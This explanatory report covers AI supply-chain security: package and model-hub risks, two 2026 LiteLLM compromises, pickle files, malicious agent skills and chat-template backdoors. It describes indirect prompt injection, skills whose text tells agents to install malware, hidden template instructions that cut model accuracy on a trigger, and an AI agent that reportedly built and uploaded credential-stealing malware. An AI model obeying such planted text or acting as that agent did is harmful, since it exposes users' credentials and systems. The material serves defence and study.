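# AI supply chain security: open-source components, vendors and hosted services, and how well guidance covers them

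## What is an AI supply chain, and how does it differ from a software supply chain?

An AI supply chain is everything an AI system depends on that comes from outside the organisation using it: models, data, code, online services and the companies that provide them. Hardly any organisation that uses AI builds everything itself. A hospital, for example, usually buys its chatbot from a vendor. The vendor builds the chatbot around a model that another company trained on data from other sources, and partly from open-source software that people outside the vendor maintain.

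The term "supply chain" comes from manufacturing, and *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) explains it with packaged food. A factory prints a batch number on each packet and records whose ingredients went into that batch. If a batch is found to be contaminated, the factory can recall those packets, and the supplier can warn every other factory that bought the same ingredient. Comparable records for AI are still under development, and most makers of large models let buyers trace little or none of what went into them.

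In a supply chain attack, the attacker breaks into a supplier to reach its customers, usually through something they already trust. The standard example is SolarWinds, a Texan software company. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid code in updates to the company's network-monitoring product, which nearly 18,000 customers received, and then spied on a smaller group that included US federal agencies, according to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Many supply chain problems involve no attacker. A supplier can go offline or withdraw a product, and its customers' systems stop working.

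### The parts

A model turns inputs into outputs (a photograph into a label, a question into an answer) using patterns learned from examples, called training data. Training produces the weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model behaves. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank paper on openness in AI, describes them as setting how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify it. Sheh and Geappen point out that vendors use the word "model" loosely. A product sold under one name may be only the weights, or it may also include hand-written rules and smaller models that check the output, and an outsider often cannot tell which.

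Around the model there is ordinary software. Much of it consists of libraries, ready-made code that programmers install from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI for the programming language Python. Libraries need other libraries, and the numbers climb quickly. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, took 48 open-source projects of the sort that make up a complete AI system and counted 4,664 direct dependencies. Once they had followed the dependencies of the dependencies, they had 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. (Their collection runs all the way from gathering data to answering users, so a firm that only calls somebody else's model needs a fraction of it.)

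Models have their own public stores, called model hubs. The dominant one, Hugging Face, has more than two million models. Developers often fine-tune these models, which means training them a little further on their own examples, and upload the results, so one model can descend from another. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) follows one small model that classifies the sentiment of a text. Security scanners had flagged it as able to run code on the computer that opens it. The model had more than 655,000 downloads, its name appeared in the code of 449 projects, 24 other models descended from it, and 82 applications on Hugging Face used it.

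A customer can also use a model without downloading it. With a model API, the customer's program sends a request over the internet to a model on someone else's computers and gets the answer back. With a hosted service, the whole application runs on the vendor's computers, and the customer uses it through a browser. Many hosted services also call a model API, often without the customer knowing whose.

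### The layers

Several groups have tried to draw the whole chain. A convenient drawing for a newcomer is in Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a March report from Plexal, a London innovation company, and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre. It has five layers, from the bottom up:

- Hardware: the processors that do the calculations, along with servers, cooling and the low-level software inside devices.
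- Compute infrastructure: the platforms that make the hardware usable, whether an organisation rents them from a cloud company or runs its own. The automated pipelines that build and release software belong here too.
- AI core, which has three parts. Data covers collecting, labelling and cleaning; algorithm covers the method of training; model covers the architecture, the weights and any fine-tuning.
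- Deployment: whatever turns a prototype into a live service and keeps it running, such as the software that delivers a model's answers to users.
- Integration and user interfaces: the screens, plug-ins and connectors through which people and other programs reach the model, and the filters on what goes in and out.

Products don't map neatly onto these layers. Someone who buys access to a model API gets most of the stack as a single product and sees only the top layer. Plexal and GCSCC therefore add eleven "grey zones" where control is split or unclear, and these roughly match what most organisations buy or download. They include open-source dependencies, pre-trained models, model APIs, agent ecosystems (software that lets a model use outside tools) and employees' unofficial use of AI.

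Which of these matter most depends on how an organisation gets its AI. *AI Supply Chain*, a project page from Oxford's GCSCC, distinguishes organisations that train models on their own premises from those that host a pre-trained model or rely on an outside API. It adds that a few providers dominate key layers, so a failure at one can affect many buyers at once. This concentration is starkest in chips. Sheh and Geappen note that Nvidia has few rivals and itself relies on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. The discussion below covers software, models and services, but not chips.

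Plexal and Oxford's GCSCC surveyed participants before a workshop in September 2025, and 18 people from 13 organisations answered, including Microsoft, Cisco, BAE Systems and GCSCC itself. Fourteen respondents (78%) reported limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain, and five (28%) had changed vendors over trust or compliance. Specialists at organisations like these probably know more about their suppliers than most buyers do, but people who sign up for a workshop on a problem also tend to have that problem. The limited visibility they reported is plausible, but the survey is too small and self-selected to measure the industry at large.

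### What ordinary software does not prepare a buyer for

Much of this is familiar to anyone who has managed software suppliers. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance issued jointly by agencies from eight countries in March 2026, starts from the principle that organisations should check AI components for everything they already check in new software. Fake packages with names one letter away from the real ones fool AI developers as easily as anyone else. But AI also differs from other software in some ways that existing practices do not cover.

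Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish "symbolic" components, whose behaviour an expert can work out by inspecting them, from "trained" ones, where inspection alone is not enough. This differs from the secrecy of closed commercial software, whose source code is hidden from buyers but can be read by the maker and any auditor the maker allows. Even a model's maker has no human-readable version of its weights.

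Software can also be protected by reproducible builds, in which an outsider compiles the published source code and checks that the result matches the distributed program bit for bit. A mismatch reveals tampering. This check doesn't work for trained models, because small variations, such as the order in which chips add up numbers, compound over millions of training steps. Two untampered runs of the same recipe therefore produce different weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. NCSC New Zealand nevertheless recommends reproducible builds for models, with a checksum (a short fingerprint computed from a file) to confirm the match. If Cesarano and Monperrus are right, that advice works for the software around a model but not for the weights.

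The buyer never sees the training data, and sometimes the developer has not really seen it either. Some very large collections are lists of web addresses, and developers download the pages and pictures themselves. Sheh and Geappen describe how an attacker can register a lapsed address on the list and put new content there. The next developer who downloads the collection then trains on the attacker's material, even though the list is unchanged. Harmful material also gets in without an attacker. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion samples used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that nobody could list all the other image generators that descended from the collection.

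A company that runs software on its own machines can decide when to install a new version, but with a hosted model the provider decides. This is true of all hosted software, but changes to a model can be harder to notice. When a web application changes, something usually looks different or breaks, whereas a changed model still returns fluent answers. According to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), the name deepseek-chat, which programs use to call a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, stayed the same through ten documented releases over 19 months. DeepSeek published those changes, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a search for undisclosed ones. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers asked 189 model APIs for a single word or word-fragment and recorded how probable the model rated it. They found 37 suspected changes, at seven of the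 ten providers. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might have expected to be the most stable.

A dated version name does not guarantee that a hosted model will keep behaving the same way. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 5,400 times how much to invest in the same startup pitch, varying only the founder's name and university. A year later, Facchini sent the same prompts to the same dated model. Its preference for founders with French names had disappeared, and its preference for graduates of elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Taken together, the nine biases tested had shifted by more than chance would explain, although no single shift passed the strictest statistical test. Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had replaced the model or only changed something around it, such as a filter or a default setting, and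 outsiders generally can't. None of the nine model providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offers a way to verify that the model now in use is the one in its published safety tests.

The last difference is that a model may act on the text it receives. A language model takes in its instructions and the document it is working on as one stream of text, so if the document contains a sentence phrased as a command, the model may treat it as an instruction and carry it out. NCSC New Zealand calls this indirect prompt injection. Databases have long had a similar problem, but programmers can use a fixed rule to keep commands and data apart in a database, and language models have no separation as firm as that. Anyone who can add text to a model's input is therefore, in a sense, one of its suppliers. Sheh and Geappen also define the supply chain this way, and they include the documents a system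 looks up while it is running.

### An insurer's claims tool

A hypothetical insurer buys a hosted tool for summarising claims, which runs on the vendor's computers. A claims handler opens a sixty-page motor claim containing the claim form, a police report, a garage's estimate and letters from a doctor. First, a search model that the vendor downloaded from a model hub converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the policy clauses with the closest embeddings. The vendor's own program then combines those clauses and the claim documents with an instruction to summarise. An open-source AI gateway (such as LiteLLM, which attackers compromised in early 2026) attaches the vendor's secret key and sends everything to a model API. The API returns a half-page summary, which the handler reads.

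| Part | Who can see the claim | Who can change the part | Who can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's program | The vendor, possibly its cloud host | The vendor | The vendor or its cloud host |
| AI gateway | The vendor; outsiders only if the code is malicious | The gateway's maintainers, and those of every library it needs, once the vendor installs their releases | The vendor, or the maintainers through a faulty release |
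| Model API | The model provider | The model provider, at any time | The model provider |
| Search model | The vendor; the model's creator sees nothing | The vendor, by loading a different file | The vendor |
| Claim documents | The insurer, the vendor and the model provider | The claimant, garage, doctor and police, who write them | The insurer, by not uploading them |

The insurer appears only in the bottom row, and its only contract is with the vendor. The model provider is a fourth party, meaning a supplier's supplier. It receives the doctor's letters but has no agreement with the insurer. The gateway's maintainers have probably never heard of the insurer and may not have heard of the vendor.

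The vendor can pin the gateway, which means staying on one exact version so that new releases do not install automatically, but a pinned gateway also misses security fixes. The vendor can keep its copy of the search model for years, even if the hub deletes the original. It can keep the model behind the API unchanged only as far as the provider allows.

An AI system can fail even when each of its parts works correctly. For example, embeddings from one search model can't be used with another, and Cesarano and Monperrus observe that no software tool records or enforces this dependency. Suppose the vendor installs a better search model but forgets to recompute the embeddings of the stored policy clauses. The search then returns the wrong clauses without an error, and the summary reads well but omits the exclusion that decides the claim. Sheh and Geappen raise a similar concern about a hospital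 chatbot that silently switches to a general model when its medical model is unavailable. The insurer's gateway may also switch to a second model provider during an outage. Unless somebody asked about this before signing the contract, the doctor's letters would go to a company that nobody at the insurer knew was involved.

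## How do attacks reach AI systems through open-source libraries and agent tools?

A one-line command installs an open-source library and all its dependencies. Nobody at the package registry reads the code first. PyPI gains 700 to 800 new projects a day and relies on users and outside researchers to report malicious ones after they are published, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

Once installed, a library's code runs with the permissions of whoever starts it. If a developer's account can read the company's cloud passwords, so can every library that the developer's programs load. A package can run code even if no program loads it, by including a configuration file that Python executes whenever it starts on that machine, according to *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an analysis by the AI security company HiddenLayer.

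Most attackers publish a new package, often under a lookalike name, and hope that somebody installs it. Others steal credentials from the people who maintain a project's code and add malicious code to a package that already has many users. Checking the spelling of the package name doesn't protect against this second method, because the name is correct. Both attacks on LiteLLM in 2026 used the second method.

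### Why attackers want an AI gateway

LiteLLM is an AI gateway like the one in the insurer's claims tool. Programs send it requests in one format, and it forwards them to whichever provider the organisation has chosen, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It needs a secret key for each provider, and the provider charges the organisation for all use of that key, no matter who uses it. An attacker who breaks into the gateway gets all the keys at once, and often cloud credentials too.

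The LiteLLM gateway is also widely used. Programs and people downloaded it 114 million times in the 30 days to 5 December 2026, according to pepy.tech's *litellm* page. Many of them didn't choose it, because thousands of other packages, including frameworks for building AI agents, depend on LiteLLM and install it automatically.

The March attackers may not have been looking for AI systems. Trend Micro, the security company that published *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*, concluded in another of its analyses that the campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure and reached LiteLLM through ordinary developer tools. The October attacker, by contrast, looked mainly for keys to model APIs while searching LiteLLM's internal systems.

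### March: credentials stolen through a security scanner

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically in its build pipeline, the chain of programs that tests and publishes each new version.

The security company SOCRadar traces the attack to late February, when an attacker exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's project on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, and stole a privileged access token. Aqua Security replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, so the attacker still had access. On 19 March a criminal group that researchers call TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy. It also moved 76 of the 77 version labels for the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines to malicious code (BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* gives 75 of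 76). Developers who requested one of those versions by its label got the attacker's code.

LiteLLM's pipeline then ran a compromised version of the Trivy scanner. In *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), gave three reasons why this was enough for the project to lose its publishing credentials. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a fixed version. All its steps shared one environment, so the scanner could see secrets meant for the publishing step. Those secrets, including the PyPI credentials, stayed in the environment permanently. This explanation fits the timing, but Dholakia and Jaff gave it as their understanding before they had finished the forensic work.

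The attacker used the stolen credentials to bypass LiteLLM's pipeline and upload two versions directly to PyPI. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded the library's gateway component, and in 1.82.8 it also ran whenever Python started. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that administrators use to log in to other machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own.

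A programming mistake exposed the malware by making it start new copies of itself until the machine crashed. Trend Micro thought nobody would have noticed it otherwise.

The malicious releases did not affect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a packaged copy of the program and everything it needs to run. LiteLLM built the image from a list of exact versions that did not include those releases. Customers of LiteLLM's own hosted service and anyone who had stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier were also unaffected.

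LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because its staff removed the packages and received the first report of malware 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when LiteLLM's 40 minutes would already have passed. As a precaution, LiteLLM told everyone who had installed or upgraded the library between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that they might be affected.

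### October: the project's own pipeline publishes the malware

Seven months later, an attack on LiteLLM took a different route to the same result. Two days after the attack, LiteLLM's director of security and one of its engineers published a detailed reconstruction, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026).

On 27 May somebody at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents write code and propose changes to projects on GitHub. Staff quickly noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key.

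The Agent Platform needed a GitHub access token so that its agents could propose changes. Its token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's permissions. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the token, which let them change any of LiteLLM's repositories. GitHub normally requires owners to confirm their identity again before a sensitive change, but not when a program uses this type of token.

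That evening, the attacker used the owner's access to run short programs inside LiteLLM's repositories. These programs collected more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. The attacker deleted the records of these runs within minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). Zanki, a researcher at the security company Socket, later found evidence of the runs (*New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, 2026).

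On the morning of 21 October the attacker tried to make LiteLLM's release pipeline take its source code from a lookalike repository. The approval rules on the release repository blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off. Publishing a version normally also required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed that requirement to publish more often, so that any two engineers could approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

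LiteLLM's pipeline then built version 1.107.0 from the attacker's code, signed it and published it. It was live on PyPI from 11:39 UTC (before 5 a.m. in California) to 13:23. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06, and LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the people who could remove them had to be woken first.

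LiteLLM's official Docker images had protected their users in March, but in October the project's pipeline published malicious images as well. The labels "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to these images for two and a half hours, and anyone who used either label to fetch an image in that time got the malware. Enterprise customers on a private release did not receive it.

In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) of the security company SafeDep found that the malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine. It also stole more than the March malware did. In *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, the German journalist Cornelißen (2026) reports that it took passwords saved in browsers, tokens from AI coding tools, and the model providers' keys from the gateway's own database.

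### Why the repairs made after March did not prevent it

LiteLLM had rebuilt its pipeline within a week of the March attack. It announced on 30 March that it now ran security scans in an isolated environment, published from a separate repository and no longer kept a permanent PyPI credential. It had switched to Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI recognises a project's registered pipeline and gives it a short-lived credential.

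These repairs made sense for the March attack, in which someone stole a publishing credential and used it from elsewhere. The October attacker didn't need to steal one because they controlled LiteLLM's genuine pipeline, to which PyPI correctly issued a fresh credential. The signature on version 1.107.0 was also genuine, because such a signature shows which system produced a file, not whether the system's owners controlled it at the time.

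LiteLLM had removed this weakness from its publishing process, but elsewhere in the company a compromised tool could still read a permanent, powerful credential. This time the tool was an agent platform instead of a scanner, and the credential was more useful to an attacker because it allowed changes to the pipeline's rules.

On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had to overcome "multiple independent security controls". The later reconstruction does not support the claim that the controls were independent, because the owner's token could switch off the approval rules, the two-person check and the physical device requirement. Jensen and Wang say the attacker could have removed the device requirement even if LiteLLM had not relaxed it. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to leave fewer suspicious entries in the logs.

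The repairs did force the attacker to disable protections in plain view about an hour before the release. An automatic alarm on that change might have stopped the attack, but LiteLLM learned of the attack only after an outsider reported the malware. None of this had shown up in the usual paperwork. LiteLLM had announced an updated SOC 2 report, an auditor's report on its security controls, six weeks earlier.

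### How many machines did the malware reach?

Nobody knows exactly how many LiteLLM downloads were of a malicious version, but the total number of downloads while one was available gives an upper limit. Trend Micro reported 3,408,615 downloads on a single day in March, or about 2,370 a minute. The current average on pepy.tech is 3.8 million a day, or about 2,640 a minute. The third column below multiplies these rates by the length of each window, using the December rate for October.

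| Attack | Minutes live on PyPI | Ceiling on malicious downloads | Malicious downloads counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, by LiteLLM's window | about 40 | 95,000 | no separate count |
| March, by the window in Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack* | 46 | 109,000 | 46,996 |
| March, by PyPI's window | 152 | 360,000 | over 119,000 |
| October, by the window in The Hacker News | 104 | 274,000 | unknown |

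Daniel Hnyk found the count of 46,996 by searching PyPI's public download records, and the programmer Willison passed it on. Both March counts are well under half of their ceilings, mainly because many installations ask for a fixed older version and never received the new one. PyPI's staff compared the malicious downloads with LiteLLM's usual traffic and concluded that 40 to 50% of installations took the newest version. If that share still held in October, a rough guess is that the malicious version had between 110,000 and 137,000 downloads from PyPI, plus an unknown number of Docker images. Ten days after the attack, the advisor Neely (2026) wrote in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* that nobody yet knew how many systems had installed the malicious version.

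The number of infected machines must be far lower than the number of downloads. A software team's pipeline typically reinstalls all its libraries on a fresh temporary machine for every proposed change, so one busy project can download the same package dozens of times in an afternoon. Security companies and mirror sites also download new packages without running them.

A low machine count can still mean serious harm, because a temporary machine that exists for two minutes may hold the credentials for a company's entire cloud account, and malware can send them away in that time. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malicious releases might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. The first figure is plausible because it works out at fewer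 than 50 downloads per organisation, which repeated automatic builds would produce. The second is harder to reconcile with 119,000 downloads, unless it includes pipelines that reused a stored copy of the package or whose secrets an infected machine could reach. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data, was one company that the March attack reached.

### Mistral's library, and packages that models invent

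Attackers took over mistralai as well as LiteLLM in 2026. Python programs use mistralai to call the models of the French company Mistral. On 11 May, researchers at Aikido Security discovered a malicious version of the library, which ran malware as soon as a program loaded it. The same campaign hit one other package on PyPI and more than 170 on npm, the registry for JavaScript, according to a summary by LiteLLM.

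LiteLLM, which also sends requests to Mistral's models, was unaffected because its programmers had never installed mistralai. They had written their own code for those requests, using a general-purpose HTTP library. Avoiding a dependency this way removes one route for attackers, but the project then has to write and maintain the code itself.

AI coding tools give attackers another way in, because models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register an invented name and wait for the next programmer who follows the same advice. Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented more than 205,000 different names. When the researchers repeated a sample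 of the prompts ten times each, 43% of the invented names came back every time. This repetition matters more to an attacker than the overall rate, because a name is only worth registering if models will suggest it again.

Those models are long out of date, and the percentages should not be applied to the coding agents of late 2026. Today's agents can also look up a package in the registry before installing it. This catches a name that nobody has registered, but not one that an attacker registered last month, since the package now exists and may have a convincing description. A programmer or agent also needs to check how old the package is, who publishes it and whether established projects use it.

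### Connectors and skills for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can act through other programs, for example to read a mailbox, search a database or change a file. Developers usually give it these abilities through connectors, many of which follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced. Connectors are programs that developers often install from PyPI or npm, so everything above about libraries applies to them too. They also handle live data, usually with their own credentials.

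In September 2025, Koi Security reported a malicious connector for sending email through the Postmark service. The first fifteen versions worked as advertised, but the next one secretly sent the connector's author a copy of every email. A review before installation would have found nothing wrong with the early versions, and users who updated automatically would have had no reason to look again.

A connector can also be dangerous even if its author isn't malicious. On 15 April 2026, the security company OX Security warned about Anthropic's kit for building MCP software. In one mode, the kit starts a connector by running whatever command it receives, so anyone who can supply the command can run programs of their choice on the machine. Each product built on the kit had to guard against this itself. LiteLLM, one such product, said an attacker would first have needed a valid key to its gateway.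 After its fix, only an administrator could access that function.

Skills, a newer kind of add-on, are folders of written instructions, sometimes with small programs, that an agent reads when it has a certain task to do. In early 2026, Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a public store for users of the agent OpenClaw, and reported that 341 were malicious. Many included instructions for the user to install a supposedly necessary program, which was malware. Tools that search packages for malicious code can miss these skills because the harmful part is an ordinary English sentence. An agent with permission to install software can also follow the same instructions.

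The October attack on LiteLLM shows the risk of such permissions. The Agent Platform's job was to propose changes, but it could also approve them and remove the approval rules. It ran as LiteLLM had intended, and no one has reported that its agents did anything wrong. On 27 May, the day the key leaked, LiteLLM published a blog post called *How we built a background agent to cover 30% of our backlog*. Agents like that are most useful when they can access everything, and developers who want to try one quickly have good reason to give it the credential they already have.

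### What each defence stops

Pinning would have protected against both malicious releases. A program that requires exactly LiteLLM 1.82.6 never receives 1.82.7. But 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depended on LiteLLM in March allowed the malicious releases, according to the same Hnyk analysis that Willison cites. Library authors have a good reason not to pin, because if two libraries require different exact versions of a third, nobody can install them together. Whoever assembles the finished application therefore has to pin its dependencies, and their dependencies too. Programmers do this with a lock file, a list of every package and version that the application uses.

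A version number is a label that can be moved to different code, and TeamPCP moved 76 of them in one evening. If the lock file also includes hashes, which are checksums of the packages' files, the installer rejects any file whose contents have changed, even if its version number is the same. PyPI warns that "pip freeze", one of the most common ways to list an application's packages, records versions without hashes. Hashes also don't show whether a file is safe. A team that created its lock file at noon on 21 October could have recorded the hash of the malicious release, and its installer would then have accepted that file every time.

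Programmers can guard against malicious new releases by setting the installer to ignore any release less than, for example, three days old. During that time, other people may discover that the release is malicious. PyPI removed both sets of malicious LiteLLM packages within three hours, so even a one-day wait would have been enough. The setting covers packages from PyPI but not Docker images, which programmers need to pin separately.

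Malware can still be found if ordinary users all wait before installing new releases, because several companies now examine releases as part of their business. In October, a researcher at a security company reported the release 27 minutes after it appeared. In the March attack, however, the warnings came from users, and a crash drew attention to the problem. Waiting does little against malware that nobody notices for a month, and it doesn't stop users from installing a package whose invented name an attacker registered long ago.

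Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen secret. LiteLLM's master key still worked four and a half months after it leaked, and a key that expired after an hour would not have. Limiting what a credential can do matters just as much. If the Agent Platform's token had allowed it only to propose changes, the attacker could not have switched off the approval rules. Only the maintainers can take these precautions. An organisation that uses the library can ask about them but usually cannot check whether they are in place.

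### The cost of waiting

Pinning versions and waiting to update protect users against bad new code but leave them exposed to flaws in the old code. In March, LiteLLM advised its users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later version once it had verified one. On 29 April, the company announced a serious flaw in the part of its gateway that checks users' keys, which could let an attacker send commands to the gateway's database. The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including the 1.82.6 release that LiteLLM had recommended in March.

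Many people seem to have stayed in that range. Version 1.83.0, which has the flaw, still had 7.5 million downloads in the quarter to early December, according to pepy.tech. Some of these downloads come from automatic builds, and a program that uses LiteLLM only as a library may not expose the vulnerable part. Even so, a good number of teams seem to have pinned a version in the spring and forgotten about it.

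Dependabot and Renovate, programs that monitor a project's dependencies and propose updates, solve part of the problem. By default, both skip the waiting period when an update fixes a known security flaw, so a team can wait a few days for new features and still get urgent fixes at once. This works only if the maintainers announce that a release fixes a security flaw and the team acts on the proposal.

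Even a short delay in installing security fixes has become riskier, because attackers read the fixes too. A fix shows which lines of code were wrong, and Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) argue in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that AI agents can immediately use this to work out how to attack anyone who has not updated. To address this, LiteLLM opened a private registry on 12 November, where organisations can get fixes for the most severe flaws before they are made public. On 23 November LiteLLM said that the security firm Trail of Bits had finished reviewing its code, and that fixes for the most severe flaws found would go to the private registry first.

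Organisations with early access to a fix gain time to update, but everyone else unknowingly runs the flawed version for longer. They are protected only as long as nobody leaks the fix and no attacker finds the flaw independently. For a gateway that holds an organisation's model keys, the most reasonable policy is probably to wait several days before installing routine releases, but to install announced security fixes the same day, after checking that the maintainers' advisory names the exact version.

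## What can a downloaded model file do to the computer that opens it?

A running model is a structure of weights and settings in the computer's memory. To share the model, a program writes that structure to a file, a step called serialization, and the recipient's program rebuilds the model from the file. Some file formats contain only data, but others contain instructions for rebuilding the model. A computer that opens such a file carries out those instructions, including any that an attacker added.

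### Pickle files

A file in pickle, the format built into Python, contains instructions that a small interpreter carries out in order, such as creating a list, filling it with numbers, or fetching a function from a library and calling it with given values. Pickle can save almost any Python object this way, which made it convenient for sharing models. But whoever writes the file chooses which functions it calls, so a malicious file can run operating-system commands and do as much damage as a malicious library. This can happen while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model, and the same file can contain a working model.

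Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *PickleBall*, a peer-reviewed study, that security researchers have warned about this since 2011. In March 2025 they still found pickle files in about 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, all created in the year to June 2026. Most of the gap probably comes from older models, which only the first figure includes. So developers seem to be abandoning pickle for new models, but the old ones remain in use, and the most downloaded of the new pickle files, with 7.2 million downloads a month, comes from OpenAI.

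PyTorch, the main software for building models, now guards against malicious pickle files by default. Its restricted loader allows only a short list of approved functions and stops if the file calls any other. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, it blocked all 84 malicious models, but also 95 of 252 harmless ones. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their own models will load, and their users may not know that the protection is gone.

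### What safetensors removes, and what it leaves

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file contains the weights and a description of how they are arranged, but no instructions for the computer to carry out. The format does not protect against backdoors in the weights themselves, which remain whatever format the weights are saved in.

The older pickle file often stays in the repository after conversion, so a program with the wrong settings can still load it. Conversion is also risky because whoever converts a pickle file usually has to open it first, which exposes the converting machine. They could also alter the weights before passing them on, and an online conversion service could do this to every model it handles. Many users depend on strangers for this step. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat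 Templates* that large developers typically publish full-precision weights, and that volunteers make most of the compressed copies people run.

A safe weights file can also come with unsafe code. Standard libraries cannot rebuild some unusually designed models from the weights and a settings file, so the developer also supplies Python code. The user's computer runs this code if the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" option. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model hubs. One example was DeepSeek-R1, a well-known open-weight model. Most of these developers presumably mean no harm, but the option gives their code the same access as an installed library.

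Attackers use model files to spread malware. On 24 November 2026 JFrog, a company that sells security scanners, found a credential-stealing program on Hugging Face presented as a Llama model. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent built the program, uploaded it, and triggered it on its own machine 14 seconds later, publishing its own keys. A second model from the same account contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

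In a larger case in May, the user only had to run a script and did not need to set a special option. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that an account copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word and added a "loader" that installed password-stealing malware on Windows. The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. The Hacker News (2026) reported a suspicion that the attacker had inflated both numbers to make the repository look trustworthy. If so, the download count is a poor measure of the number of victims.

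### Chat templates and the malspark scan

People who run language models on their own computers often use GGUF, a format that packs the weights and everything else the model needs into one file. Like safetensors, GGUF contains no code that runs when the weights load. But the file usually includes a chat template, a small program that prepares the model's input.

Before each reply, the template combines the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier answers into a single text for the model to read, and marks who wrote each part. The software that runs the template normally blocks its access to files and other programs. But the template can add text that the user never sees, and the model may treat this text as an instruction from the developer. A template can therefore do harm without direct access to the computer, by getting the model to give bad advice or an agent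 to misuse its tools.

Fogel and colleagues tested this on 18 models, altering only the template, not the weights. When a question contained a trigger phrase, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Without the phrase, accuracy did not measurably change, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the alteration. Hugging Face's automatic scans did not flag the altered files. Some of the researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, but the attacks of November 2026 show that the danger was not only theoretical.

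On 26 November the security project malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by 27 November.

The first account, Mir2k, published two models with a Windows program hidden in a part of the file that the usual software ignores. The models loaded normally. Days later, the account changed their templates so that every answer began with a command. If a user copied the command into Windows and ran it, the hidden program started. It could steal passwords from browsers, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency.

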